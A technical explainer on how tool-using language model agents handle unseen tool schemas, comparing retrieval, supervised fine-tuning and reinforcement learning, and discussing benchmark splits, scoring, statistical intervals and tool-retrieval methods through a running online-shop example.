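# Tool-using language models and unseen tool schemas: retrieval, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

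## How a language model reads a tool schema and calls a tool

A tool-using language model can operate other software, called tools, such as a shop's order database, a calendar or a search engine. The model only produces text, so it uses a tool by writing a short request, called a tool call, in a fixed format. An ordinary program reads the request, runs the matching tool and adds the result to the model's input. A model that keeps calling tools until it has finished a task is an agent.

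Each tool comes with a schema, a short text that gives the tool's name, its purpose, and the names and types of its arguments (the values it needs to run). Providers rename tools, rewrite descriptions and add new products, so a deployed agent eventually encounters an unseen tool, whose schema was not in its training data. How well the agent handles such a tool depends partly on how its developers prepared it. The three main methods are retrieval, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

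### A schema and a call

Suppose a shop gives its support agent a handful of tools, one of which looks up an order. In JSON, the notation that most systems use, its schema could be:

```json
{
  "name": "get_order",
  "description": "Look up one order and return its status and items.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Order number with its prefix, e.g. W-2001"
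      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  }
}
```

A customer asks whether order 1042 has shipped and wants to cancel it if it has not. The model writes:

```json
{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "W-1042"}}
```

The name is a letter-for-letter copy from the schema. The order number took more work, because the customer left out the prefix and only the argument's description shows that the database expects one. The shop's program runs the look-up and returns:

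```json
{"order_id": "W-1042", "status": "processing", "items": ["desk lamp"]}
```

The model then generates text again from a prompt that now includes the request, its own call and this result. The order has not shipped, so the model should next call another tool, `cancel_order`, with the same order number. Once the shop's program confirms the cancellation, the model replies to the customer in an ordinary sentence and stops. The recorded sequence of calls and results is called a trajectory.

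OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps. The application sends the model a request along with the available tools, receives a call, runs the code, sends the output back, and receives either a final answer or more calls. The model never runs anything itself, so the application can inspect or refuse a call before it has any effect.

### Why an unseen tool can work at all

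A schema reaches the model as ordinary text in the prompt. OpenAI inserts schemas into the system message, the instructions that precede the conversation, and bills for them as input. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows the template its service fills in, which contains a line announcing that tools are available, some formatting rules, the schemas in JSON, and then any instructions the developer has added. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) uses a simpler prompt in its experiments, with a sentence of instruction, the list of tools as JSON, the format for a call, and a reminder to answer directly if no tool applies.

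A little notation from *GenesisFunc* (2026), simplified here, makes the consequence plain. Write *q* for the user's request, *T* for the list of tools and *S* for the sequence of calls. Then

*S* = *g*(*q*, *T*),

where *g* is the model with its trained weights. Training fixes *g*. The tool list *T* is an input, and a developer can replace it between one request and the next. Nothing in this arrangement ties the model to the tools in its training data. If it can follow written instructions, it can read the schema of a tool that nobody had built when its training ended, copy the name and fill in the arguments. Researchers call this zero-shot use, meaning use without any further training for the task. *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026) credits Hsieh and colleagues (2023) with showing that documentation can be enough for strong zero-shot tool use.

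### Why training can teach reliance on names

Training may nevertheless teach a model to rely on tool names instead of reading the descriptions. If thousands of training examples pair every question about an order with a call to `get_order`, a model can reproduce those calls either by reading the descriptions or by associating orders with that name. Both methods score equally well in training, and the difference shows only when the names change.

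Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested for this difference in *Hammer* by replacing the function and parameter names in a test set with random strings. The descriptions still contained everything needed to make the right call, but the performance of xLAM-1B-fc, a small model that other researchers had fine-tuned for tool calls, dropped sharply. The performance of their Hammer model, which they had trained on examples with randomised names, dropped much less. They also describe subtler problems. A function named `fetch_data` may read from a database in the training data and from an external service in use. A parameter named `timeout` may take a whole number of seconds in one system and the text "10s" in another.

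Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this reliance on tool names symbolic anchoring. In one test, they kept a familiar tool name but rewrote the description to forbid the tool's use. After 800 steps of supervised fine-tuning, a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 50.4 points lower on these tools than on unaltered ones. The gap was 29.8 points before fine-tuning, so the model already relied on names to some extent and the training increased that reliance.

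Part of the habit comes from pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns from general text. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports that small models often write plausible tool names that are not in the schemas they are given, much as an agent might write `get_order_status` when the shop's tool is `get_order`. Renaming the tools to suit the models, instead of retraining the models, improved performance by up to 17%. The experiments used only small models, so they don't show how far the largest commercial models share the weakness.

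### Where a call can go wrong

An agent can fail at finding a tool, choosing it, filling in its arguments, or putting several calls in the right order. Fixing one of these failures often doesn't help with the others.

When there are too many tools to show the model, the application first has to search its catalogue for likely candidates. A shop with a dozen tools can put every schema in the prompt, but a company with thousands cannot, because each schema takes up space and costs money. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn, though it calls this a soft limit. If the search misses `get_order`, even a perfect model has no schema to work from.

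The model chooses which tool to call from the schemas in its context. It might have to choose between `get_order`, `list_orders` and `track_parcel`, and for some requests it should call no tool at all. Training can easily weaken its ability to recognise those requests. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a popular set of 60,000 examples, the models made more accurate calls but became worse at recognising when none of the available functions fitted the request.

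Filling in the arguments is often harder than choosing the tool. In 2024, Lin and colleagues scored models once on the function name alone and once on the name and arguments together, using F1, which penalises both missing and superfluous answers. Both of the following models are now old, but averaged over five tests, GPT-4 dropped from 88.3 to 78.8 out of 100 when arguments were included, and the much smaller Qwen2-7B-Instruct dropped from 85.9 to 59.8. According to *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026), researchers still tend to treat a call as a single unit and rarely study its arguments separately.

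If `cancel_order` also required a reason and the customer had given none, a careful agent would ask for one. Anthropic warns developers that its small Haiku models may infer missing parameters instead. Both companies offer a strict mode that forces every call to fit its schema. This prevents malformed calls but not wrong values. A call with "1042" instead of "W-1042" would still pass, because the schema requires only a string.

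When a task needs more than one call, the sequence matters. The shop's agent has to look up the order before cancelling it, because the customer wants to cancel only if the lamp has not shipped. Lv and colleagues tested what happens when the required sequence changes. They reversed a dependency between tools, so that the tool that used to come second now supplied the other's input, and documented the change. The models' accuracy fell steeply whether they had been trained with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and they often kept to the sequence they had seen in training.

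### Planning accuracy and the calls it passes

Planning accuracy is the share of decisions in which the agent names the right tool or correctly stops, regardless of the arguments. Exact match is a score that counts an answer only if it equals the reference answer. Its meaning depends on whether the evaluator compares the tool name alone or the whole call. Here are four calls that the shop's agent might write as its first step.

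| Tool and order number | Tool name | Whole call | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order`, W-1042 | right | right | The status comes back |
| `get_order`, 1042 | right | wrong | The database finds no such order |
| `get_order`, W-1024 | right | wrong | The status of a different order comes back |
| `cancel_order`, W-1042 | wrong | wrong | The shop cancels an order that nobody has checked |

An agent that wrote each of these calls once would have a planning accuracy of 75% and an exact match on whole calls of 25%. The third row is the most awkward in practice because the call runs without error, and the agent may then wrongly tell the customer that the parcel is on its way.

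Published results show the same gap. In *Tools as Continuous Flow for Evolving Agentic Reasoning*, Huang, Shang and colleagues (2026) argue that their planner, FlowAgent, handles unseen tools better than older methods do. Their main results table lists exact match on tools under planning accuracy and exact match on argument values in a separate group. With a seven-billion-parameter model, FlowAgent scored 0.77 on tools and 0.59 on argument values. Their headline figure for unseen tools, 78%, is a planning accuracy.

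### Retrieval, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Retrieval changes the prompt but not the model's weights. A search program selects the few schemas from a large catalogue that seem to fit the request and adds them to the prompt. It can also add a retrieval hint, which is a past trajectory similar to the current case, or the next step from that trajectory, offered as advice.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's weights until it reproduces example tool calls. Each example pairs a request and a list of tools with the reference calls. For instance, the customer's question and the shop's schemas would be paired with a call to `get_order` with the argument W-1042.

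In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score can include partial credit. Under the rule Laskar and colleagues used, calling `get_order` with 1042 instead of W-1042 would earn half the full reward.

### From fixed tool lists to the Model Context Protocol

Older dialogue systems matched each request to one of a small set of intents that developers maintained by hand. Three projects from 2023 moved away from this approach and made unseen tools a research question. Gorilla and ToolLLM showed how a language model could work with thousands of programming interfaces, or APIs. ToolLLM searched a pool of more than 16,000, too many to expect a model to have practised with each one. The third project, API-Bank, provided a test. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025)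 gives its size as 73 APIs and 314 dialogues, which covers the evaluation part, while Lin and colleagues count 2,138 APIs and 1,888 dialogues, which covers the training part. Results from that period are now mainly of historical interest. On the second of two API-Bank levels that Lin and colleagues used in 2024, GPT-4 scored 69.6 for naming the function and 57.0 when the arguments were also counted.

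Using unseen tools was once a research question but is now routine, largely because of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A company that wants agents to use its software runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools. An application built around a model requests the server's list of tools and passes their names, descriptions and argument schemas to the model. This works even if the people who trained the model have never heard of the company.

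The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification, *Tools*, also lets a server's list of tools change over time, and the server can notify connected applications when it does. Tool names only have to be unique within a server. If two servers each offer a tool named `search`, the specification advises the application to tell them apart, for instance by putting a server identifier in front of the name. The model then receives the prefixed name instead of the original.

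Model Context Protocol (2026) reported in its release announcement that developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month. Downloads are a loose measure, since automated systems can fetch the same package repeatedly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a firmer sign of variety, with a count of more than 950 servers in the directory for the company's Claude models. Each server can offer several tools, and its owner can revise their schemas at any time.

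## Defining "unseen" and building a test for it

Whether a tool counts as unseen depends on which component's training data you check. Suppose the shop's developers fine-tuned their agent only on calls to `get_order` and `cancel_order`, but trained its retriever on a public collection full of order tools. A new tool called `list_orders` could then be unseen for the agent but familiar to the retriever. Pretraining data is harder to check, because the companies that train large models rarely publish it. *STUN-Bench* (Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta, 2026) defines a tool as unseen if it is absent from both the retriever's training data and the stored examples that the retriever searches, and makes no claim about pretraining.

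A tester also has to specify what is new about the tool. Adding a prefix to a familiar tool name and switching from shopping tools to medical ones both produce schemas that were not in the training data, but they require very different things of an agent.

### Requests, tools, feedback and domain

Lv and colleagues divide distribution shift, the difference between what an agent met in training and what it meets in use, into changes to requests, tools, feedback and domain. At step *t*, the agent chooses its next action from the history

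*h*ₜ = (*q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁),

where *q* is the user's request, each *a* is an earlier action and each *o* is the result that came back. One misread result can therefore spoil all the decisions after it. This is why a change in feedback needs its own test, even if the schemas stay the same.

Lv and colleagues shift the requests by making their wording vaguer or burying them in irrelevant detail. In the shop, "Has order 1042 shipped?" might become "That lamp I got for my sister, is it still with you?" They also delete facts needed to complete the task, to see whether the agent declines. To shift the feedback, they make a tool return loose text instead of JSON, an error message, an empty result, or a notice that the agent should use a different value or tool. If `get_order` returned a notice that order numbers now start with "ORD-", the agent would have to repeat its call with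 the new prefix.

A domain shift changes the requests, tools and feedback together. Lv and colleagues trained their agents on 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing, then replaced each tool with a counterpart from medical registration. For example, a tool that found a place's coordinates became one that found a medical facility's coordinates. The dependencies between the tools stayed the same, so an agent that had learned the general pattern could still use it.

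### Changes to tools, from mild to severe

Changes to the tools themselves range from cosmetic to fundamental. The table shows these changes applied to the shop, ending with a new domain.

| Change | In the shop | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed tool or argument | `get_order` becomes `fetch_purchase`, and `order_id` becomes `ref` | Copy the new names from the schema |
| Reworded description | "Look up one order" becomes "Retrieve the record of a single purchase" | Recognise the same function in other words |
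| Added look-alikes | `get_order_draft` and `get_order_archive` join the list | Tell similar tools apart |
| Familiar name, new meaning | `get_order` now covers only archived orders, and `fetch_purchase` covers current ones | Believe the description over the name |
| Reversed dependence | `get_order` used to supply the parcel number for `track_parcel`, and now needs that number from it | Plan the calls in a new order |
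| New domain | A clinic's `get_appointment` and `cancel_appointment` replace the shop's tools | Apply the habit of checking before cancelling to unfamiliar material |

A test that only renames tools can change the names slightly or completely. Lv and colleagues changed `search_map_coordinates` to `lookup_location_latlong`, which keeps the meaning, and `get_adult_cost_by_name` to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, which adds a meaningless element. They also replaced names with codes such as `Tool_c3d8`, similar to the random strings Lin and colleagues used. An agent that relies on remembered names will call a tool that no longer exists, but the application will at least receive an error.

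Changing what a familiar tool does while keeping its name is more dangerous because the old call still runs. In another of Lv and colleagues' tests, a tool for calculating ticket prices kept its name and arguments, but its documented multiplier changed from 0.5 to 0.1. An agent that relied on the old rule would quote the wrong price without any visible error.

The table is ordered by how much of its training an agent has to set aside, but this order doesn't always match measured difficulty. For example, Lv and colleagues' RL-trained agent performed better with the medical tools than with reversed dependencies.

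### Splitting the data by tool

To test an agent on unseen tools, a developer has to first choose which tools to test and then remove every training example that uses them. Developers usually make a test set by holding back some of the recorded requests, without sorting them by tool. If the shop has 1,000 recorded requests and trains the agent on 800, the other 200 are new to the agent, but they probably call for the same tools.

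Even well-known benchmarks can have this problem. ToolBench, the set of generated requests released with ToolLLM, has test groups for "unseen" tools, which the later benchmark StableToolBench reuses. Chakraborty and colleagues examined 729 StableToolBench test requests and found all of them in ToolBench's pool of 196,023 requests, which other researchers use to train retrievers or to supply agents with past examples. Removing those requests still left labelled examples in the pool for every correct tool in the two single-tool "unseen" groups.

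Chakraborty and colleagues built a cleaner split by choosing 172 tools and removing every example that gave one of them as the answer or mentioned it by name. This left 90,704 examples and reversed the result of a comparison between a system that chose tools from descriptions alone and one that also searched past requests. Searching past requests raised accuracy from 52.8% to 58.7% when the test tools were still in the pool, but lowered it to 42.2% on the clean split. Chakraborty and colleagues do not show that any published ranking would change, and their audit does not cover ToolLLM's main experiment on unseen tools because that experiment gave the agent the correct tools directly.

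A test for unseen tools therefore needs to check for shared functions as well as copied requests. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) reports that none of its 145 test requests appears word for word in its training data, but that 135 of the 217 functions needed for the test also occur in training. The benchmark shares these functions by design, which is reasonable for measuring performance on a known set of services. But only 18 of its tasks use unseen functions alone, too few to support a firm conclusion about performance on unseen functions.

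A simple way to choose the held-out tools is to run each tool's name through a hash, a fixed calculation that turns text into an apparently random number. *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index Lowers Retrieval* (2026) holds out 7,905 of the 26,423 tools in one catalogue this way. A second hash assigns each tool to a development half, for adjusting the system, or a test half, for the final score. Nobody can favour easy tools, and adding a tool later doesn't change where the others are assigned.

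Hashing can put `get_order` in training and the almost identical `get-order_v2` in the test, so developers should group such tools before splitting them. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) describes a suitable way to match names, which removes version suffixes and ignores differences in case, hyphens and underscores. The paper uses this matching for scoring, where it can be too lenient for a test of renamed tools. If the shop has withdrawn `get_order_v1`, a call to it will fail, but the scorer will still match it to `get_order_v2`.

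Near-duplicate requests need a similar check. Chakraborty and colleagues compared numerical representations of the requests' meanings, with a score of 1 for a perfect match. They removed 1,916 examples using a threshold of 0.95, but 319 of the 729 test requests still had a paraphrase in the pool that scored at least 0.90. When they lowered the threshold to 0.90, past requests no longer helped, even when the pool included the test tools, though they ran that comparison only once. A result that depends this much on the threshold should be reported at more than one threshold.

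### Matching the tasks

The most commonly omitted control is the same method's score on matched tasks with seen tools. Without it, a low score on unseen tools might only mean that those tasks were harder.

*ToolCompass* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two benchmarks, each with some tasks that required tools held out of training. On FTRL, nearly every method scored higher on the tasks with unseen tools. GPT-5.5, which was prompted but not trained, scored 33.1 with seen tools and 54.3 with unseen ones, so the 32 tasks with unseen tools were evidently easier than the other 168.

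On AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, scores were instead lower with unseen tools. A nine-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning completed 70.8% of tasks with seen tools and 61.2% with unseen ones. The unfamiliar tools probably don't account for the whole drop of 9.7 points, because four models that were only prompted, without this training, dropped by an average of 9.4 points on the same two groups of tasks.

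To separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the tasks, a tester can subtract one drop from the other:

effect = (*S*ₜᵣₐᵢₙₑ𝒹 − *U*ₜᵣₐᵢₙₑ𝒹) − (*S*ᵤₙₜᵣₐᵢₙₑ𝒹 − *U*ᵤₙₜᵣₐᵢₙₑ𝒹),

where *S* is the score with seen tools and *U* the score with unseen ones. Here the effect is only 0.3 points. That figure is rough, because the prompted models differ from the Qwen model in many other ways, and Fang and colleagues suspect that some had met related apps in their own training. The untrained version of the same Qwen model would be a better control, but the main comparison does not include it.

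Using the same tasks throughout is better still. To test a renamed tool or a reworded description, the tester runs each task once with the original schema and once with the altered one, keeping the prompt, step limit and all other settings the same. Adding look-alike tools also lengthens the tool list, so the control list should gain an equal number of unrelated tools.

An entirely new tool has no original version to compare with, so the tester can train two copies of the model, one with examples of the tool and one without, and give both the same test. Chakraborty and colleagues did this with a retriever, training each copy on 87,599 examples. Including the test tools in the training data raised the share of requests with a correct tool in the top five results from 87.3% to 92.9%, a gain of 5.6 percentage points.

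*AutoTool* (2025) also keeps the tasks fixed. It reports that an agent's scores on a mathematics test and a question-answering test fell by less than 2% when the agent could choose only from 886 unseen tools instead of the full set of 1,346. But the full set included those 886 tools, and the agent often chose them, so the experiment probably understates the difference between seen and unseen tools.

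### Scoring the call and its effect

A tester should score the tool name, the arguments and the effect of the call separately, and check that the scoring is correct. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 tasks from four well-known benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official result on 92 tasks (18.5%).

Some of the errors favoured the agent and others penalised it. In one task, a customer asked to return two orders and the agent passed the conversation to a human without calling the return tool. The benchmark gave it a pass because the expected final state was an unchanged database. In another task, the agent made all the right calls but failed because its reply did not contain 1628, a total that wrongly included flights the customer was cancelling. Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend separate scores for tool calls, task completion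 and the verified outcome.

To verify the outcome, a tester has to check the records themselves. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a medical benchmark that tells the agent it has written to a patient's record when no record has changed. The grader then scores the message. The shop's tester should query the order database after a call to `cancel_order` and accept any sequence of calls that safely produces the right result.

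One simple baseline for checking whether a test requires any skill is an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. For instance, when a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the database should stay as it is, so an agent that never replies can pass. *MultiVerse* (2026) reports that a do-nothing agent passed 0 of 397 tasks in its own benchmark.

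Another useful baseline is a program that matches words in the request to tools without a language model. Chakraborty and colleagues trained one on the ToolBench pool after removing the copied and nearly copied test requests. It still chose the right tool 81.7% of the time, 23 points better than their best system with a language model. On requests for held-out tools in their clean split, it scored zero because it can only give answers that occurred in its training data. The shop's tester could also try an agent that always calls `get_order`, which may do well if most customers ask about deliveries.

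### Level and drop

Suppose method A scores 90% with seen tools and 70% with unseen ones, while method B scores 60% and 58% on the same tasks. A drops by 20 points and B by 2, so B is less sensitive to the change, but A still scores 12 points higher on unseen tools.

Someone choosing between the methods mostly needs the level, meaning the score itself. If a share *u* of requests involves unseen tools, the expected scores are

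A: 90 − 20*u*  and  B: 60 − 2*u*.

A is ahead for every value of *u* from 0 to 1. The drop instead measures how much a test on familiar tools would overstate a method's performance. With A, the error rate triples from 10% to 30%. A shop that planned its staffing around one failure in ten would have a serious problem, even though it chose the better method.

A small drop in accuracy can also reflect a low starting score. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) made each agent's first tool call fail, for instance with a timeout, and checked whether the agent recovered. The accuracy of LoopTool-32B, a model trained for tool use, fell 39.6 points, from 77.9% to 38.3%. The much smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell only 17.4 points, from 51.8% to 34.4%, but still finished below LoopTool-32B. Reporting only the drops would make the weaker model look like the safer choice.

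### How many test cases are enough

A score from a limited number of cases is an estimate. If the cases are independent and the agent gets a proportion *p* of *n* cases right, the standard error is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a score of 76% on 140 cases, the standard error is √(0.76 × 0.24/140), or about 3.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 83%. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take about 780 cases.

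Comparing two methods on separate sets of 140 cases is harder still, because both scores are uncertain. At this level of accuracy, the difference would have to be about 10 points before its interval excluded zero. Running both methods on the same cases can make a smaller difference detectable. Suppose only A succeeds on 15 of the 140 cases, only B succeeds on 5, and both have the same outcome on the rest. A's lead is then 7.1 points, which would be inconclusive on separate sets but here has an interval of about 1 to 13 points.

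However, the cases are often not independent, because an agent that misunderstands `get_order` will probably fail on many requests that need it. Suppose the 140 cases cover 14 tools with 10 cases each, and results for the same tool have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, and the interval widens from 7 points either way to about 12. Adding tools therefore narrows the interval more than adding requests for the same ones. Chakraborty and colleagues allow for this correlation by resampling whole tools to calculate their intervals. They report a 5.6-point advantage for familiar tools, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 8.2.

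Repeating the test can also change the score. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same model 23 times on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, which uses a language model as the judge. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Both the agent's behaviour and the judge's criteria varied between runs, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the spread.

### Graded changes in ToolRobustBench

Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) follow much of this procedure in *ToolRobustBench*. They wrote 40 deterministic tools, which always return the same result for the same arguments, so outages and changes in live services cannot affect the scores. Their main experiment uses 16 of the tools, 48 unaltered tasks and seven models. They altered the tasks in 14 ways, each at light, medium and heavy strength, and used each unaltered task as the control for its altered versions. Including repeated control runs, this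 produced 15,456 results.

The 14 alterations belong to four families. In Lv and colleagues' terms, one family changes the tools, one changes the requests, two change the feedback, and none changes the domain. The shop examples below are illustrations, and the success rates are averages over the seven models.

| What changes | Example in the shop | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The original task | 97.9% |
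| Tool names and descriptions | `get_order` becomes `fetch_purchase` | 91.8% |
| The user's request | The customer mentions two orders but asks about one | 77.3% |
| The running of the tool | The look-up times out after returning part of the order | 68.8% |
| The tool's output | The result lacks the shipping status | 45.5% |

Changes to a tool's output lowered every model's success rate the most. Removing information from the result was the hardest single change, with an average success rate of 14.2%, followed by changing the result's structure (46.0%) and unstable execution (46.9%). The models succeeded 93.0% of the time with renamed tools and 92.7% with less specific descriptions. A developer who tests only new names and descriptions could therefore miss a much larger problem when a provider changes what its tools return.

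Average success fell from 86.9% with light alterations to 72.4% with medium and 49.1% with heavy ones, but this varied by model. With heavy changes to names and descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still succeeded 93.1% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 72.9%. Neither is among the strongest models now available.

The 14.2% figure exaggerates the models' weakness, because some of the tasks may have been impossible. A human reviewer examined 60 results with missing information and judged that the answer was at least partly recoverable in 68.3% of them. For the heavy version, the share was only 35%, and only one of 48 heavy cases was solved by any model. The light version gives a fairer comparison because the reviewer found every sampled answer at least partly recoverable. Even so, fewer than half of the light cases were solved by any model.

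Zheng and colleagues also traced each failure to its earliest cause. When they changed names, descriptions or requests, about nine in ten failures began when the model chose the wrong tool. When they changed the output, about nine in ten began with wrong values. The cause affects what a developer should fix. On 30 tasks with altered requests, telling GPT-5.4 mini to reason carefully about the arguments left its score at 21, because the model was failing at an earlier stage.

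Combining two changes usually lowered success more than either change alone. For five selected pairs at medium strength, average success was 44.8%, compared with 62.1% for the harder change in each pair on its own. A real software update can easily rename a tool and restructure its output at the same time, so testing each change separately may overestimate how well a model will handle updates.

ToolRobustBench cannot show how well training carries over to new tools. Zheng and colleagues tested existing models without controlling their training data, so we don't know whether the models had already seen the original schemas or the altered ones. Each task also involves only one tool call, so the benchmark doesn't test reversed dependencies or long plans. To test those, a developer would have to add such tasks to a split by tool.

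Changes to names and descriptions can lower accuracy far more when they mislead. In AgentRobustBench, Zhou and colleagues gave the correct tool a misleading description and added a competing tool with an attractive suffix such as `_Fast` or `_Budget`. Across 21 models, these and similar changes to advertised costs and response times lowered accuracy by about 40 points. Adding look-alikes, mostly with the same name as the correct tool, usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points, while typing errors and accurate rewording lowered it by less than 5. The drops are not perfectly comparable, because one of the five sources in the unaltered test contributed no cases to the tests with look-alikes or misleading descriptions, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 5 points and 40.

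## Retrieving tool descriptions and past plans

Developers use "retrieval" for two procedures. Tool retrieval determines which tools the agent can call, while a retrieval hint only suggests which one to call next. If the hint is wrong, the right tool's schema may still be in the prompt, and the agent has to decide whether to follow the hint.

### From a request to a short list of tools

Most tool retrievers rely on an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The application embeds every schema in the catalogue in advance. When a customer asks whether order 1042 has shipped, it embeds the request too and gives each tool a score, usually the cosine similarity:

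sim(*q*, *t*) = (**q** · **t**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**t**‖),

where **q** is the vector for the request and **t** the vector for the schema. The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The application ranks the tools by score and puts the top *k* schemas in the prompt. The model never sees the others.

An older method, BM25, scores tools by the words they share with the request. Neither BM25 nor a general embedding model needs training on tools, but developers often fine-tune an embedding model on pairs of requests and correct tools, which can greatly improve retrieval. *LoSemB* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared retrievers on a group of ToolBench requests that need several tools from one category. BM25 scored 13.3, a general embedding model from OpenAI 26.3, and a small fine-tuned model 54.0. The score averages recall (the share of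 needed tools that the retriever finds) and precision (the share of retrieved tools that the task needs) over the top three and top seven results. Even a perfect retriever would score well below 100, because few requests need seven tools.

### The ceiling on tasks that need several tools

Suppose a task needs three tools and the retriever finds each with an independent probability of 0.9. The probability that all three reach the prompt is

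0.9³ = 0.729,

so an agent that never made a mistake of its own would still lack a tool in 27% of tasks. With five tools, the probability drops to 59%. To have all three tools present 95% of the time, the retriever would need to find each one 98.3% of the time.

In practice, misses are rarely independent. A vague request can make the retriever miss all three tools at once, which concentrates the failures in fewer tasks. A retriever that finds each tool 90% of the time could supply all three in anywhere from 70% to 90% of tasks, depending on how the misses overlap.

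*PCTD* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the top ten results included every needed tool. Its benchmark contains generated conversations with a phone assistant that has 237 tools, and some subject areas do not occur in the training data.

| What the request needs | Familiar areas | Held-out areas |
|---|---|---|
| One tool | 100.0% | 95.4% |
| Several tools from one category | 95.4% | 63.8% |
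| Several tools from different categories | 73.3% | 55.5% |

When a request needs only one tool, retrieval scores are less than 5 points lower for unseen tools than for seen ones. The gap is more than 30 points when a request needs several tools from one category, so a test with only single-tool requests would understate it. Errors compounding across three tools would not explain a gap this large, since 0.954³ is still 87%. Requests for several tools must also be harder to match in other ways.

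Showing the model more schemas makes it more likely that the right tool is among them, but also makes the choice harder. In *ToolSearcher*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the number of results per search for a four-billion-parameter agent with a catalogue of about 16,000 tools. The F1 score of its final selection rose slightly from 0.531 with five results to 0.540 with 20, then dropped to 0.412 with 40. F1 was higher with smaller catalogues, reaching 0.700 for 4,000 tools and 0.651 for 8,000 with five results per search. Adding tools can therefore make existing ones harder to find, even if their schemas never change.

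### Why a trained retriever misplaces new tools

Fine-tuning moves the vector for a request closer to the vectors for its correct tools and away from others. The retriever learns where to place each known tool's vector from the training data. It places a new tool's vector using only the text of the tool's schema, with weights trained on other tools.

Zhuang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants mocktail recipes for a family gathering. The correct tool belonged to a cocktail database that was missing from the training data. The retriever instead returned a general recipe tool, which matched the word "recipes" but was not specific to cocktails.

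They measured the problem by removing some of the test tools from a retriever's training data while keeping the test requests the same. On ToolBench requests that can combine tools from different categories, the retriever's score fell in relative terms by 4.6% with a tenth of the test tools unseen, 13.8% with a fifth and 21.7% with three tenths. The largest drop was from 58.9 to 46.1. Each score covers both seen and unseen tools, so the loss on the unseen tools alone was probably greater.

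Part of that loss may come from having less training data. Removing a tool also meant removing every request that used it, which cut the training set from 25,044 requests to 11,261 in the most severe test. The group of requests for tools from one category gives a better comparison, because its training set shrank by only 9%. Its score still fell by 18%, from 54.0 to 44.4, so unseen tools seem to cause much of the loss. Chakraborty and colleagues' comparison, which kept the number of training examples equal, also suggests this.

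With 30% of the test tools unseen, the fine-tuned retriever still scored higher than OpenAI's general embedding model on all five sets of requests, though the lead on UltraTool was only 26.9 to 26.6. A general model might well do better than a fine-tuned one in a catalogue where most of the tools are new.

Some systems train the language model to produce a special token for each tool instead of using a separate retriever. These systems cannot select an unseen tool until someone gives it a token and retrains the model.

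### An error bound and what it means

Zhuang and colleagues explain the loss with an inequality:

error on unseen tools ≤ error on seen tools + KL(*P*ᵤₙₛₑₑₙ ‖ *P*ₛₑₑₙ).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero if they are identical. Here it compares the distribution of unseen tools' vectors with that of seen tools' vectors. The retriever's error rate on new tools should be no higher than its usual error rate plus an amount that grows with this divergence. This is only an upper limit, so new tools can differ greatly from seen ones and still be easy to find.

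The inequality does not hold in general as written. Suppose a retriever always fails on weather tools and never on others. If weather tools make up 50% of the seen tools and 60% of the unseen ones, the error rate rises by 0.10, but the KL divergence between the two mixtures is only 0.02. Pinsker's inequality gives a valid bound of √(KL/2) on the increase, which is just over 0.10 here. Under this corrected bound, a bigger difference between the seen and unseen tools still allows a bigger error.

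### Placing new tools with the help of past requests

LoSemB, the method that Zhuang and colleagues propose, uses records of which tools people needed for which requests. It works in four steps.

1. It builds a graph that links each past request to the tools it required.
2. It blends each known tool's vector with those of its neighbours in the graph and records how far the vector moves. This shift reflects how people use the tool, which the schema alone may not reveal.
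3. For each new tool, it takes an example request, finds the most similar past requests and looks up the tools they used. It then adds a weighted average of those tools' shifts to the new tool's vector.
4. When a user sends a request, it finds a few similar past requests, keeps only the tools with links to them, and ranks those tools by vector similarity.

The third step can be written as

**e**ₙₑ𝓌 = **e**ₜₑₓₜ + Σⱼ *w*ⱼ Δⱼ,

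where **e**ₜₑₓₜ is the vector from the schema's text, Δⱼ is the shift of known tool *j*, and *w*ⱼ is larger if more of the similar requests used that tool.

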